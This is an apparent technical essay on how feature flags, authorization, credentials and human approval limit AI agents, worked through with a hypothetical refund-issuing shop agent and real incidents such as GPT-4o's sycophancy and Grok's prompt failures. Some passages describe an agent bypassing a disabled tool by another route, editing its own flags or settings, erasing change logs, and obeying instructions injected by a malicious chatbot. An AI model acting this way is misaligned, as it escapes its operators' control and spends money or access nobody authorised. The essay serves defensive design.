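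xAI then used ablations to find the lines responsible. One encouraged Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third asked it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok joined in. According to xAI, these lines also led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances.

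As with Knight Capital's trading code, something obsolete had stayed in the system until an unrelated update revived it. Publishing the prompt probably couldn't have prevented this, because the old instructions came from other code. A company can guard against it by checking the finished text just before sending it to the model:

```
text = build_prompt(session)
if text not in approved_prompts:
    text = last_approved_prompt
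    alert staff
```

If the prompt includes details such as the customer's name, the check should cover only the fixed parts.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. It had edited Grok's regular prompt at about the same time, adding that Grok shouldn't avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that a similar line was still in the revised prompt after the apology, and calls xAI's account a flimsy excuse. With two changes so close together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

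### Prompt edits as a quick remedy

The ability to change a prompt quickly has also limited the damage from faulty models. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

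OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. Asking people whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery. The refund shop would have the same problem with customer ratings, since customers will rate an agent highly if it pays out too much.

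OpenAI's staff gave two explanations for the sycophancy. On April 29, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who blamed the system prompt that accompanied the update. That prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone, much like one of the lines that later caused trouble at xAI. OpenAI's fuller account three days later focuses on training, where several changes looked beneficial separately but may have been harmful together. Both explanations could be right, but OpenAI replaced the model after editing the prompt, so it evidently didn't consider the edit sufficient.

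xAI made a similar temporary repair in July 2025. When users asked its new model, Grok 4, for an opinion, it would sometimes search for Musk's views and align its answer with them. Willison (2025) records that xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its own independent analysis. xAI also said it would correct the behaviour in the model itself.

### Requests that reach the wrong model

A routing fault can affect so few requests that it is hard to notice. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's report on a period of poor answers, explains that from August 5, 2025 some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 greatly increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent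 to the wrong type of server.

The routing was "sticky", so once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to follow. Without stickiness, a user who sent 50 requests at the original fault rate of 0.8% would have had a 33% chance of at least one bad answer (1 − 0.992⁵⁰), but seldom more than one or two. With it, most users saw nothing wrong while a few got bad answers repeatedly. Stickiness is useful in a percentage rollout because each customer keeps the same tools, but it also concentrates the harm on fewer people. An average over all users would have hidden those few, so a company should also look at its worst sessions.

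Two other faults overlapped with this one. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and the other made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. As in 2026, the overlap made the pattern of complaints confusing. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, but customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds waited longer. FAUN.dev dates the completed fix to September 16 on Google's Vertex AI and September 18 on Amazon's Bedrock.

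OpenAI had a much more obvious routing failure when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. ChatGPT used an "autoswitcher" to decide which requests needed a model that reasons for longer. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post preserved by Willison (2025) that the switcher had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI also adjusted the rule for choosing between models and promised to make it clearer which one was answering. VentureBeat reported that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, which let them avoid the switcher.

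### Flagged requests that go to a weaker model

Some routing deliberately gives users a less capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system for detecting work on frontier language models could make Claude less effective without the user's knowledge. The policy appeared only in the model's system card, a long technical document. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. But a customer can't distinguish a hidden safeguard from a fault, and could spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

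Anthropic now routes several kinds of request this way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automatic checks can send requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and many requests about biology to Opus 5. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar rules for Opus 5.5.

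The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memories and search results, so an agent can change models because of a web page its user never saw. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

Companies that use the API have to set up switching themselves. Anthropic's guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how. Until a company does this, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a reason for stopping.

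Suppose the shop tests its refund tool on one model, and then a customer's message about a faulty bottle of weedkiller triggers a switch to another. The flag for the refund tool is still on, although nobody has tested the new model with it. The router can check which model wrote each call:

```
if call.name == "issue_refund" and call.model not in tested_for_refunds:
    return hold_for_human(call)
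```

The shop should run its refund tests on the fallback model too, or staff may find themselves approving these calls indefinitely.

### How long the faults lasted

| Case | Who made the change | Testing beforehand | How the company noticed | Time until the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI, after a launch review | Automated tests, experts, a small user trial | Early use and feedback | About 3 days to the prompt edit, 5 to the old model |
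| Grok, May 2025 | Somebody who bypassed review | No review | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grok, July 2025 | Whoever updated code outside the prompt | Not stated for this update | Staff saw bad replies | 16 hours to shut-off |
| GPT-5 switcher, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Part of a day |
| Claude routing, August 2025 | Anthropic, partly through a routine server change | Missed the fault | Users' reports | 30 days, and up to 44 on other clouds |
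| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Anthropic, after review and testing | Internal tests and code reviews | Users' reports, then broader tests | 4 to 34 days |

The obvious faults ended within about a day, while the subtle ones lasted up to several weeks. Published evidence suggests Anthropic had the most thorough testing of these companies in 2026, but two of its three changes still lasted longer than either OpenAI fault. To find subtle faults sooner, the shop could log the prompt version, model and effort level with every tool call. It could then compare refunds before and after each change instead of relying on customers to report problems.

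An agent's faults can be both subtle and expensive. At 12 refunds a minute, the shop issues about 587,500 in 34 days. If a prompt change made the agent wrongly approve 1% more, the shop would pay about 5,900 undeserved refunds before it reversed the change.

### Telling the model not to use a tool

The shop could try to stop refunds by adding "Do not issue refunds" to the system prompt. The agent would probably follow this instruction almost every time, but the refund tool would still work, so the shop would be relying on the model to comply in every conversation. If the router blocks refund calls instead, they fail even when the model makes them, though the router's code still has to be correct.

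Suppose that customers continue to ask for refunds at the usual rate:

| Control | Refunds still issued each day |
|---|---|
| Instruction, ignored 1% of the time | 173 |
| Instruction, ignored 0.1% of the time | 17 |
| Router refuses every refund call | 0 |

These figures assume that failures are random, but some customers will keep trying new wording until something gets past the instruction, and they can share what worked.

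Other text can also weaken an instruction, though it can't change what the router does. xAI found that lines about tone and engagement unintentionally led Grok to neglect its values. At the shop, a marketing team might add "Do everything you can to make the customer happy" to the same prompt and undermine the ban on refunds. The conversation might also already contain a promise of a refund, which the model may try to honour.

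Prompt edits also work better on some subjects than on others. In New York Times tests summarised by The Decoder, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions by July 11, 2025, but its answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Today's models follow instructions much more reliably than Grok did then, so prompts are more useful for guiding agents, but they still aren't a dependable way to keep an agent from using a tool that sends money.

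The best arrangement uses both the router and the prompt. The router blocks refunds while they are turned off, and if they are already off when a session starts, the program also adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to offer to put the customer in touch with a member of staff instead.

Some rules have to stay in the prompt because ordinary code can't easily check them. For example, the shop may want its agent to suggest a replacement before a refund, or to be especially patient with a customer whose parcel has gone missing twice. The shop should expect the model to break such rules occasionally, and set `refund.limit` low enough that it can afford the mistakes.

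## Is a feature flag an access control?

A feature flag differs from an access control because it only affects programs that look it up. The shop's router looks up `tool.issue_refund` and refuses every refund call when the flag is off. With authorization, the system that holds a resource, such as the shop's payment system, checks whether a particular identity may perform a particular action. That check applies to every program that asks for a refund, whether or not the program reads flags.

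| | Feature flag | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this behaviour be on now, for this customer or session? | May this identity do this to this resource? |
| Where the check happens | In the program that runs the agent | In the system that holds the resource |
| Default | Whatever the programmer chose | Refusal |
| Who may change it | Often product managers, engineers and operators | Usually security staff or the resource's owner |
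| How current the answer must be | A delay of seconds or minutes is often harmless | It must include any ban that came before the thing it protects |
| What the logs contain | Who edited the flag, and the value each lookup returned | Which identity asked, for what, and the decision |

*Why Agent Systems Need Feature Flags, Not Just Permissions*, an article from FeatBit, which sells a flag platform, points out that security or platform teams often control permissions, while product, engineering or operations teams control releases. If a flag were the shop's only barrier to refunds, anyone who could edit it could let the agent pay out money. That might include a product manager who only meant to run an experiment.

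### The credential behind the tool

A credential is a secret, such as an API key, that proves a program's identity. The refund tool uses one to sign in to the payment system. If the shop hides the tool from the model or has the router refuse the call, the credential still works.

Suppose the agent also has a tool for running small scripts, and the payment credential is in a file on the same server. A script could use the credential to call the payment system directly, bypassing `issue_refund`, so the flag would have no effect. The payment system would receive a valid request and pay. To withdraw the ability completely, the payments team has to revoke the credential or remove its permission to issue refunds.

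A credential can also be valid but too broad. If the payment system checks only that the request comes from the shop's agent, a customer could persuade the agent to refund somebody else's order. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns about this problem. The payment system can prevent it by checking who the agent is acting for and whether the order belongs to that customer.

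### Checks on the user's own machine

A rule is weaker if it is enforced on a computer the user controls. For example, Claude Code's managed settings override a developer's settings. But Anthropic explains that a developer with administrator rights can edit the managed settings file on their machine, so companies may use device-management software to restore it on a schedule. The settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who calls Anthropic's API from another tool.

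An administrator can weaken a local rule by accident. If Claude Code doesn't have operating system permission to read the managed file, and no other administrator policy is present, sessions start without the file's rules. An administrator who tried to protect the file by making it readable only to administrators could therefore switch off the whole policy. By contrast, if Claude Code can open a list of bans but can't interpret it, it also withholds the permissions that the same policy grants, so that they never apply without the bans.

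Local rules are still useful for preventing accidents. But if a company never wants an agent to change its main code repository, the server that holds the repository should reject the change. This works regardless of which program sends the request or who administers the laptop.

### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

Authorization can also go wrong if a server uses an old copy of the permissions. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. The system, also called Zanzibar, stored more than two trillion permission entries, with copies in over 30 locations. A change could take several seconds to reach them all.

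The researchers call this danger the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add some new text. If a server checks Bob's access using permissions from before the removal, Bob can read text that Charlie wrote after Bob lost access. Something similar can happen when Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves new documents into it. A server that has received Charlie's change but not Alice's would show Bob the documents.

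Zanzibar prevents this by giving every change a timestamp that reflects the true order of events, and by attaching a token called a zookie to content:

1. When Charlie is about to save the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar uses the latest permissions for this check and returns a zookie containing the current time.
2. The application saves the zookie together with the text.
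3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the zookie with its request. Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the zookie.

The times are therefore always in this order:

```
Bob's removal < zookie saved with the text ≤ permissions used to check Bob
```

Any copy of the permissions that Zanzibar may use for this check includes Bob's removal, but it doesn't have to be the latest copy. Most documents haven't changed in the last few seconds, so Zanzibar can usually answer from a nearby copy, which keeps the system fast. It answered more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds. Bob might still be able to open an unchanged document for a few seconds after the removal, but he can't read newer content.

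Flag platforms don't generally offer this guarantee. Suppose staff add a rule to the refund flag that the agent must never refund gift cards, and the shop starts selling them a minute later. A router that polls every hour could keep refunding gift cards for most of an hour, because nothing makes it load the rule before sales start. Staff could delay sales until every router has the rule, or the payments team could make the payment system reject these refunds.

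Access control systems and feature flags also handle failure differently. Google's services have to refuse access if they can't get an authorization from Zanzibar, its authorization system, so Google kept Zanzibar available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. If a flag lookup fails, the application can use an old value or a default written in the code.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

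Revoking a credential can take longer than turning off a flag. Many systems use temporary credentials called access tokens. In Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, each token contains its permissions, its expiry time, and a signature proving that Entra issued it. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the service receiving the token checks these details itself, without contacting Entra. A token that Entra has already issued can therefore keep working until it expires, even after somebody withdraws the agent's access.

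Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the normal lifetime of these tokens as 60 to 90 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, Azure DevOps could take up to an hour to react when a user's account was deleted.

Microsoft's newer method has Entra notify services when something important happens, such as an administrator disabling an account. Microsoft says that the notice usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership and access policies can take up to a day. If the shop's payment system worked the same way, the agent could issue this many refunds before it lost access:

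| What staff do | Longest delay | Refunds in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the flag, with polling every minute | 1 minute | 12 |
| Disable the agent's account, with notices | 15 minutes | 180 |
| Disable the agent's account, without notices | 60 to 90 minutes | 720 to 1,080 |
| Remove the agent from a group | 1 day | 17,280 |

Services that receive notices can also accept tokens that last up to 28 hours, because they no longer rely on expiry to end access. But if a notice never arrived, the agent could issue 20,160 refunds before its token expired.

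Continuous access evaluation is more limited for programs' identities than for people's. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities (preview)* describes a trial that works only with Microsoft Graph and excludes "managed identities", which Azure manages for a program. An agent may well use a managed identity, so the shop should test how long revocation takes before relying on it as a backup for the flag.

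The payment system could shorten the delay by keeping its own list of blocked identities and checking it at every refund. Or the shop could use tokens that last five minutes, which would limit the agent to 60 more refunds. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use, without removing the risk. The annoyance matters less here because an agent's program can renew a token without interrupting anyone. But if the sign-in service failed, refunds would stop within five minutes.

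### What the flag vendors recommend

Unleash's *Runtime Control for AI Agents* presents flags as the way to govern what agents do. The program keeps the flag rules in memory and checks the agent's "permissions" there, because a network request at every step would slow the agent down. Unleash also argues that a gateway that can only allow or block a call makes it hard to give a tool to a few customers first. It recommends authorization as one of five layers, but it also describes flags as enforcing "authorization scopes", which could lead a reader to think that a flag is enough.

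FeatBit separates the two more strictly, saying that permissions should determine what an agent can ever reach, and flags should determine which of those things it can do today, and for whom. FeatBit's *How to Control AI Agents in Production with Feature Flags* recommends flags for "release decisions, not security theater". The company also warns against using permissions to run a rollout. If the shop had to edit the payment system's permissions every time it extended refunds to more customers, each step would be slow, and a mistake could break payments.

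FeatBit's position is stronger. Unleash's argument about speed justifies keeping flags in memory, but not skipping authorization for important actions. Zanzibar's checks usually took a few milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to produce its next call. The shop makes only 12 refunds a minute, so it can easily authorize each one.

### Guidance from outside the industry

Both companies sell flags, so independent advice is useful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using a central system to check an agent's identity and permissions at every request. They warn that a program that checks permissions only at startup may keep acting on permissions that are out of date.

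One of their examples resembles the refund shop. A company gives its customer-support agent a scheduling component from another vendor, with broad access from the start. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on cached permissions. The company hasn't separated its agents properly, so the attacker can move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies also recommend widening an agent's access in phases and reducing it after failures, and flags make both easy. However, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent fits that advice only if the refunds are small and the payment system strictly limits what the agent can do.

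Security specialists agree on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, but it is harder to apply to agents. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Reading a customer's address makes sense for a question about a delivery, but not for one about opening hours.

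*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the problem into five levels. For the refund agent, they would be:

- which tools the model can see
- whether the current step needs a refund at all
- which order, card and amount the refund may involve
- how much of the customer's record the tool returns to the model
- how much of this access a sub-agent receives

Flags work well for the first level, but the payment system has to enforce the third because it has the order and card details. The survey also reports that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate such controls. A keyword search of 103 agent benchmarks in *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) identified only eight as covering authorization.

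### Do agents choose the least powerful tool?

Authorization limits which tools an agent may use, but the model still chooses among them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do it, three of which had more power than necessary. The other three sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often a model used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

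Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models, which may do better.

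This could also affect kill switches, because an agent may treat a refusal like any other failure. If the shop turns off `issue_refund`, the agent might try a tool for adjusting account balances instead. Yang and colleagues used temporary errors rather than refusals, so their results don't show how often this would happen. But the shop can prevent this workaround by having the payment system block every way the agent could send money.

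Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models the same tasks and told them how powerful each tool was. In one task, the model had to assign an employee a new manager. The description of the ordinary personnel tool ended with "write, cost 3/10", while the description of a tool that wrote directly to the database ended with "administer, cost 8/10".

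These labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Labels that gave each tool's response time instead had no such effect, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text alone. But on most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until every ordinary one had failed once, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked.

Parkinson and colleagues got better results when they combined the labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool. Seven of the eight models then completed a larger share of tasks without any powerful tool. In the best case, that share rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so nearly half the tasks still ended in failure or involved a powerful tool. They therefore recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it. The shop could add the labels to its tool descriptions in an afternoon.

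*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should be able to change while the agent works, but with more resistance to more consequential changes. The shop's `refund.limit` is a simple version of this because small refunds go through and larger ones need a person's approval. The paper also notes that approval systems rarely account for how often an agent has already asked. A router could do this by sending the third request for the same refund to a supervisor.

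### Combining authorization, flags and approval

A refund should go ahead only if every check allows it:

```
proceed = payment system authorizes this agent, customer and order
          and the flag is on
          and (no approval is needed, or a person approved this exact refund)
```

Turning the flag off can stop a refund that the payment system would allow, but the flag can't give the agent any power that the system denies it.

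Suppose the payment system lets the agent refund only to the card that paid for the order, and at most 100 at a time. The router holds anything over 50 for approval. If one layer fails, the others limit the damage:

| What fails | What the other layers stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| An employee turns refunds on for everyone by mistake | Refunds to other cards, and unapproved refunds over 50 | Refunds up to 50 to customers who shouldn't have the tool yet |
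| A bug makes the router skip its flag and approval checks | Refunds to other cards or over 100 | Refunds up to 100, even when the flag is off |
| A thief steals the agent's credential | Refunds to the thief's card or over 100 | Unwanted refunds to real customers |
| Somebody removes the payment system's limits | Unapproved refunds over 50 that go through the router | Any refund that avoids the router |
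| Staff approve a fraudulent request for 5,000 | The whole refund | Nothing |

A customer who falsely claims that a cheap parcel never arrived would pass every check, so the shop still needs to look for fraud.

The layers also have to be independent. If the payment system read its limits from the same flag platform as the router, one mistaken edit could remove the limits in both. Similarly, if only the router checks for approval, a faulty router could skip that step. For refunds over 50, the payment system could prevent this by requiring an approval digitally signed from a staff account.

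As with health checks on releases, each extra layer also blocks some valid refunds. If each of the three layers wrongly refused 1% of them, about 513 valid refunds a day would fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring a control's wrongful refusals and its burden on users, as well as the attacks it prevents.

### Who may change the flags?

A flag can't restrain anyone who can edit it, including an agent. If an agent can write to the flag platform, it could turn on a tool that staff have turned off. If it can write to its own settings file, it could delete the rule that requires approval. It might do this because of an attacker's hidden instructions, or because it treats the restriction as a fault blocking its task.

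Companies may have good reasons to let agents change feature flags. Unleash offers a connector that lets a coding assistant create flags and change rollouts. A developer can then ask the assistant to write a new feature and put it behind a flag. But if the assistant's credential also covers the flags that limit what it can do, the assistant can loosen those limits.

The remedy is to use separate credentials, each with only the access that its holder needs:

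| Holder | Flag platform | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent's router | Read flags | Issue refunds within the limits |
| Coding assistant | Create and edit flags in the test environment | No access |
| Operators on duty | Turn refunds off | No access |
| Release managers | Turn refunds on, with a colleague's approval | No access |
| Payments team | No access | Change the agent's limits or cancel its credential |

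The router should keep its credentials out of the conversation and away from any tool that runs scripts, so the model never handles them. No single holder can then both turn on refunds and raise the payment system's limits.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

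For an agent on a developer's computer, an administrator account should own the settings file, and the agent should run under an ordinary account that can't edit it. Claude Code partly supports this on Windows. It can read managed settings from a part of the registry that ordinary users can edit, but it ignores that part if an administrator has set a policy elsewhere. The protection disappears if the developer runs the agent with administrator rights, so the company should enforce its most important rules on its servers.

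The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log of flag changes. Otherwise it could turn on a tool, use it and erase the evidence, and staff might never find out why the refunds had started.

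## What should one flag cover, and what does switching it off undo?

The flag `tool.issue_refund` covers everything the refund tool can do. The shop could instead control parts of the tool separately, which would let it extend the agent's powers in smaller steps. Turning a flag off doesn't undo what the agent has already done, whatever the flag covers.

### Four sizes of flag

The shop could draw the line in four places:

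| What the flag controls | Looser setting | Tighter setting |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tool | The agent prepares and pays refunds | The agent does neither |
| Issuing, separately from drafting | The agent prepares and pays refunds | The agent prepares refunds and staff pay them |
| The limit | The agent pays up to $50 alone | Staff approve every refund |
| Approval | The agent pays any refund alone | Staff approve every refund |

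A flag for a whole tool is easy to understand, but it grants too much at once. A shop that only wanted help writing up refunds would also have to let the agent pay them.

Drafting refunds is worth separating from paying them because drafting doesn't require access to the payment system. Staff issue the refund using their own logins, so the shop can withhold the payment credential from the agent until the shop is ready to let it pay. The cleanest way to separate the two is to make drafting its own tool, `draft_refund`.

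A separate approval flag adds little, since setting `refund.limit` to zero already sends every refund to staff. The two settings could also conflict, such as a limit of $50 with approval turned off, and a programmer would have to decide which takes precedence. Three flags are therefore enough for refunds: one for drafting, one for issuing and one for the limit.

Splitting every tool this finely would be excessive. With three on-off flags for each of its 12 tools, the agent would have 36 flags and about 69 billion possible states, instead of 4,096 with one flag per tool. Testing every pair of flags would take only nine configurations instead of seven. Upkeep is the larger burden, because each flag needs an owner, a default, targeting rules and a plan for outages. An operator in a hurry might also turn off the wrong flag, so the shop should keep one flag for each tool that stops it entirely,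 whatever the finer flags allow.

A tool is worth splitting if its parts differ in how much harm a mistake would do or how easily staff could correct it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's agency for the digital industry, describes how the software company Dayos applied a similar test to its IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30%, it proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

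Dayos counts requests for access among the fully reversible 60%. That seems optimistic, because withdrawing access that staff shouldn't have given doesn't make somebody forget a confidential file they've read.

### General-purpose tools

Flags per tool work best when each tool does one thing. A shell (which runs typed commands), a web browser, or a tool that runs code can each do the work of many tools. If the shop turns off a tool for deleting files but leaves the agent a shell, the agent can still delete files. IMDA notes that an agent operating a computer through its screen and keyboard can do anything a person could do there.

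Turning off the shell would solve the problem, but the agent would also lose its harmless uses. The shop could try to ban particular commands, but there are many ways to write the same command. Anthropic recommends enforcing limits at the network level when rules about command text aren't enough.

The limits therefore have to apply to what the tool can reach, which means files, networks and credentials. For a tool that runs scripts, the shop might set:

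```
scripts.folders     = ["this session's working folder"]
scripts.websites    = ["the courier's tracking service"]
scripts.credentials = []
```

The operating system enforces the list of folders, and a gateway between the script and the internet enforces the list of websites. The empty list means scripts can't use the payment credential. These values can be dynamic configuration, so the shop can add a website without a new release. But the script must not be able to change them, and the security team should set the outer limits separately, as the payment system does for refunds.

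In a test by Google and Singapore's government, an agent operated a browser to test chatbots, including a malicious one that the testers had set up to put instructions in its replies. In some cases the agent followed the instructions and opened whatever web address it received. A list of permitted sites could have blocked those visits even though the agent had been fooled.

Such limits can also reduce the need for human approval. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, let its programmers run coding agents inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. The agents could then run some commands without constantly asking for permission.

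Credentials can carry their own limits. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them. The cap would protect the company however the agent tried to make the payment, as long as every route to the bank account went through this check.

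### An agent that starts small

Narrow permissions are only practical if the agent can still do its work. Babu (2026), in *AgentBetta*, tested an agent that starts with very little and adds only what it turns out to lack. Its configuration has eight parts, including the model, the amount of text the model sees, the tools, the permissions and the time limits. The system works as follows:

1. It chooses a small starting configuration from the description of the task.
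2. The agent attempts the task, and a separate check decides whether it succeeded.
3. If it failed, the system uses evidence such as a refused permission or a timeout to diagnose which part was inadequate.
4. It expands only that part and tries again.
5. After a success in a test environment, it can reduce one part and repeat the task to find out whether the agent needed it.

The system can request a permission but can't grant one to itself. On 58 test tasks, it did almost as well as an agent that had everything from the start:

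| Configuration | Tasks completed | Median number of tools | Median text allowance, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always small | 4 of 58 | 0 | 8,000 |
| AgentBetta without diagnosis | 9 of 58 | 0 | 8,000 |
| AgentBetta | 53 of 58 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Everything from the start | 54 of 58 | 5 | 64,000 |

Starting small resulted in one fewer successful task. In the wider set of experiments, expanding only the diagnosed parts rescued 89% of the tasks that had failed at first. Expanding everything rescued 92%, but typically changed all eight parts.

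These results come from a simulation with fixed responses, which tests the method of expansion rather than a language model's abilities. The median of zero tools also depends on the mix of tasks, since Babu designed only 25 of the benchmark's 245 tasks specifically around a missing tool. The system recognised only 35% of the cases where the agent lacked a tool, partly because some tasks gave no sign that they needed one.

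With real models, the results were mixed. AgentBetta completed 87.4% of a set of function-calling tasks, compared with 83.9% for a standard agent, but used about 17% more tokens. In a trial with eight programming tasks, it succeeded in 6% of runs, while a specialised coding agent succeeded in 75%. With a second model, AgentBetta and three other methods scored the same.

The refund shop should expand the agent's permissions after the agent has made good decisions, rather than copy the rule of expanding after a failure. If a limit stops the agent from granting a customer an undeserved refund, the conversation is unsuccessful, but that is no reason to give the agent more power.

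The reductions in step 5 are easier to adopt. In half of 156 attempts to remove a tool after a success, the agent could still do the task. The shop could replay old conversations in a test environment with one tool missing, and withdraw any tool that the agent never seems to need. Babu restricts these experiments to environments where repeating an action does no harm, which rules out replaying real refunds.

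### Widening the refund tool in stages

The three refund flags let the shop widen the agent's power in four stages:

| Stage | `tool.draft_refund` | `tool.issue_refund` | `refund.limit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | On | Off | $0 |
| Issue with approval | On | On | $0 |
| Issue up to $50 alone, for 5% of customers | On | On | $50 for 5%, $0 for the rest |
| Issue up to $50 alone, for everyone | On | On | $50 |

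While the agent only drafts refunds, the shop can compare its drafts with what staff decide. The shop should hide some drafts until staff have made their own decision, because people who see a suggestion tend to accept it. At 17,280 refunds a day, the shop would soon have thousands of comparisons without letting the agent pay anyone.

Issuing refunds with approval tests the connection to the payment system as well as the agent's judgment. But if each approval takes 30 seconds, 12 refunds a minute will keep six people busy around the clock, and they may start to approve everything. IMDA suggests monitoring how often staff overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low refusal rate could mean that staff have stopped checking or that the agent is usually right. To tell which, the shop can add some incorrect test refunds and count how many the staff catch.

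The shop then lets the agent pay up to $50 alone for 5% of customers. A day at 5% gives 864 refunds, and for simplicity suppose that all of them are for $50 or less. If staff check every one and find no bad refunds, the true rate of bad refunds, p, could still be as high as 0.35%, at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)^864 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/864) ≈ 0.35%
```

At full scale, 0.35% of 17,280 refunds is 60 bad ones a day. Longer trials rule out more:

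| Time at 5% with no bad refunds | Refunds checked | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Bad refunds a day at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 864 | 0.35% | 60 |
| 1 week | 6,048 | 0.05% | 9 |
| 30 days | 25,920 | 0.012% | 2 |

The higher the limit on each refund, the longer the trial the shop needs. Sixty bad refunds a day, with a limit of $50 each, would cost up to $3,000 a day, which a large shop might accept for a short time. With a limit of $500, the same number could cost up to $30,000 a day, so a longer trial would be worthwhile.

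The calculation assumes that staff recognise every bad refund. If they check only 100 of the 864 and find none, the rate could be as high as 3%, or about 510 bad refunds a day at full scale. If they check all 864 and find one, the rate could be as high as 0.55%, or about 95 a day.

It also assumes that refunds are independent, but bad refunds tend to come in groups because a thief who finds wording that works will reuse it. A quiet day might only mean that no thief has found the wording yet.

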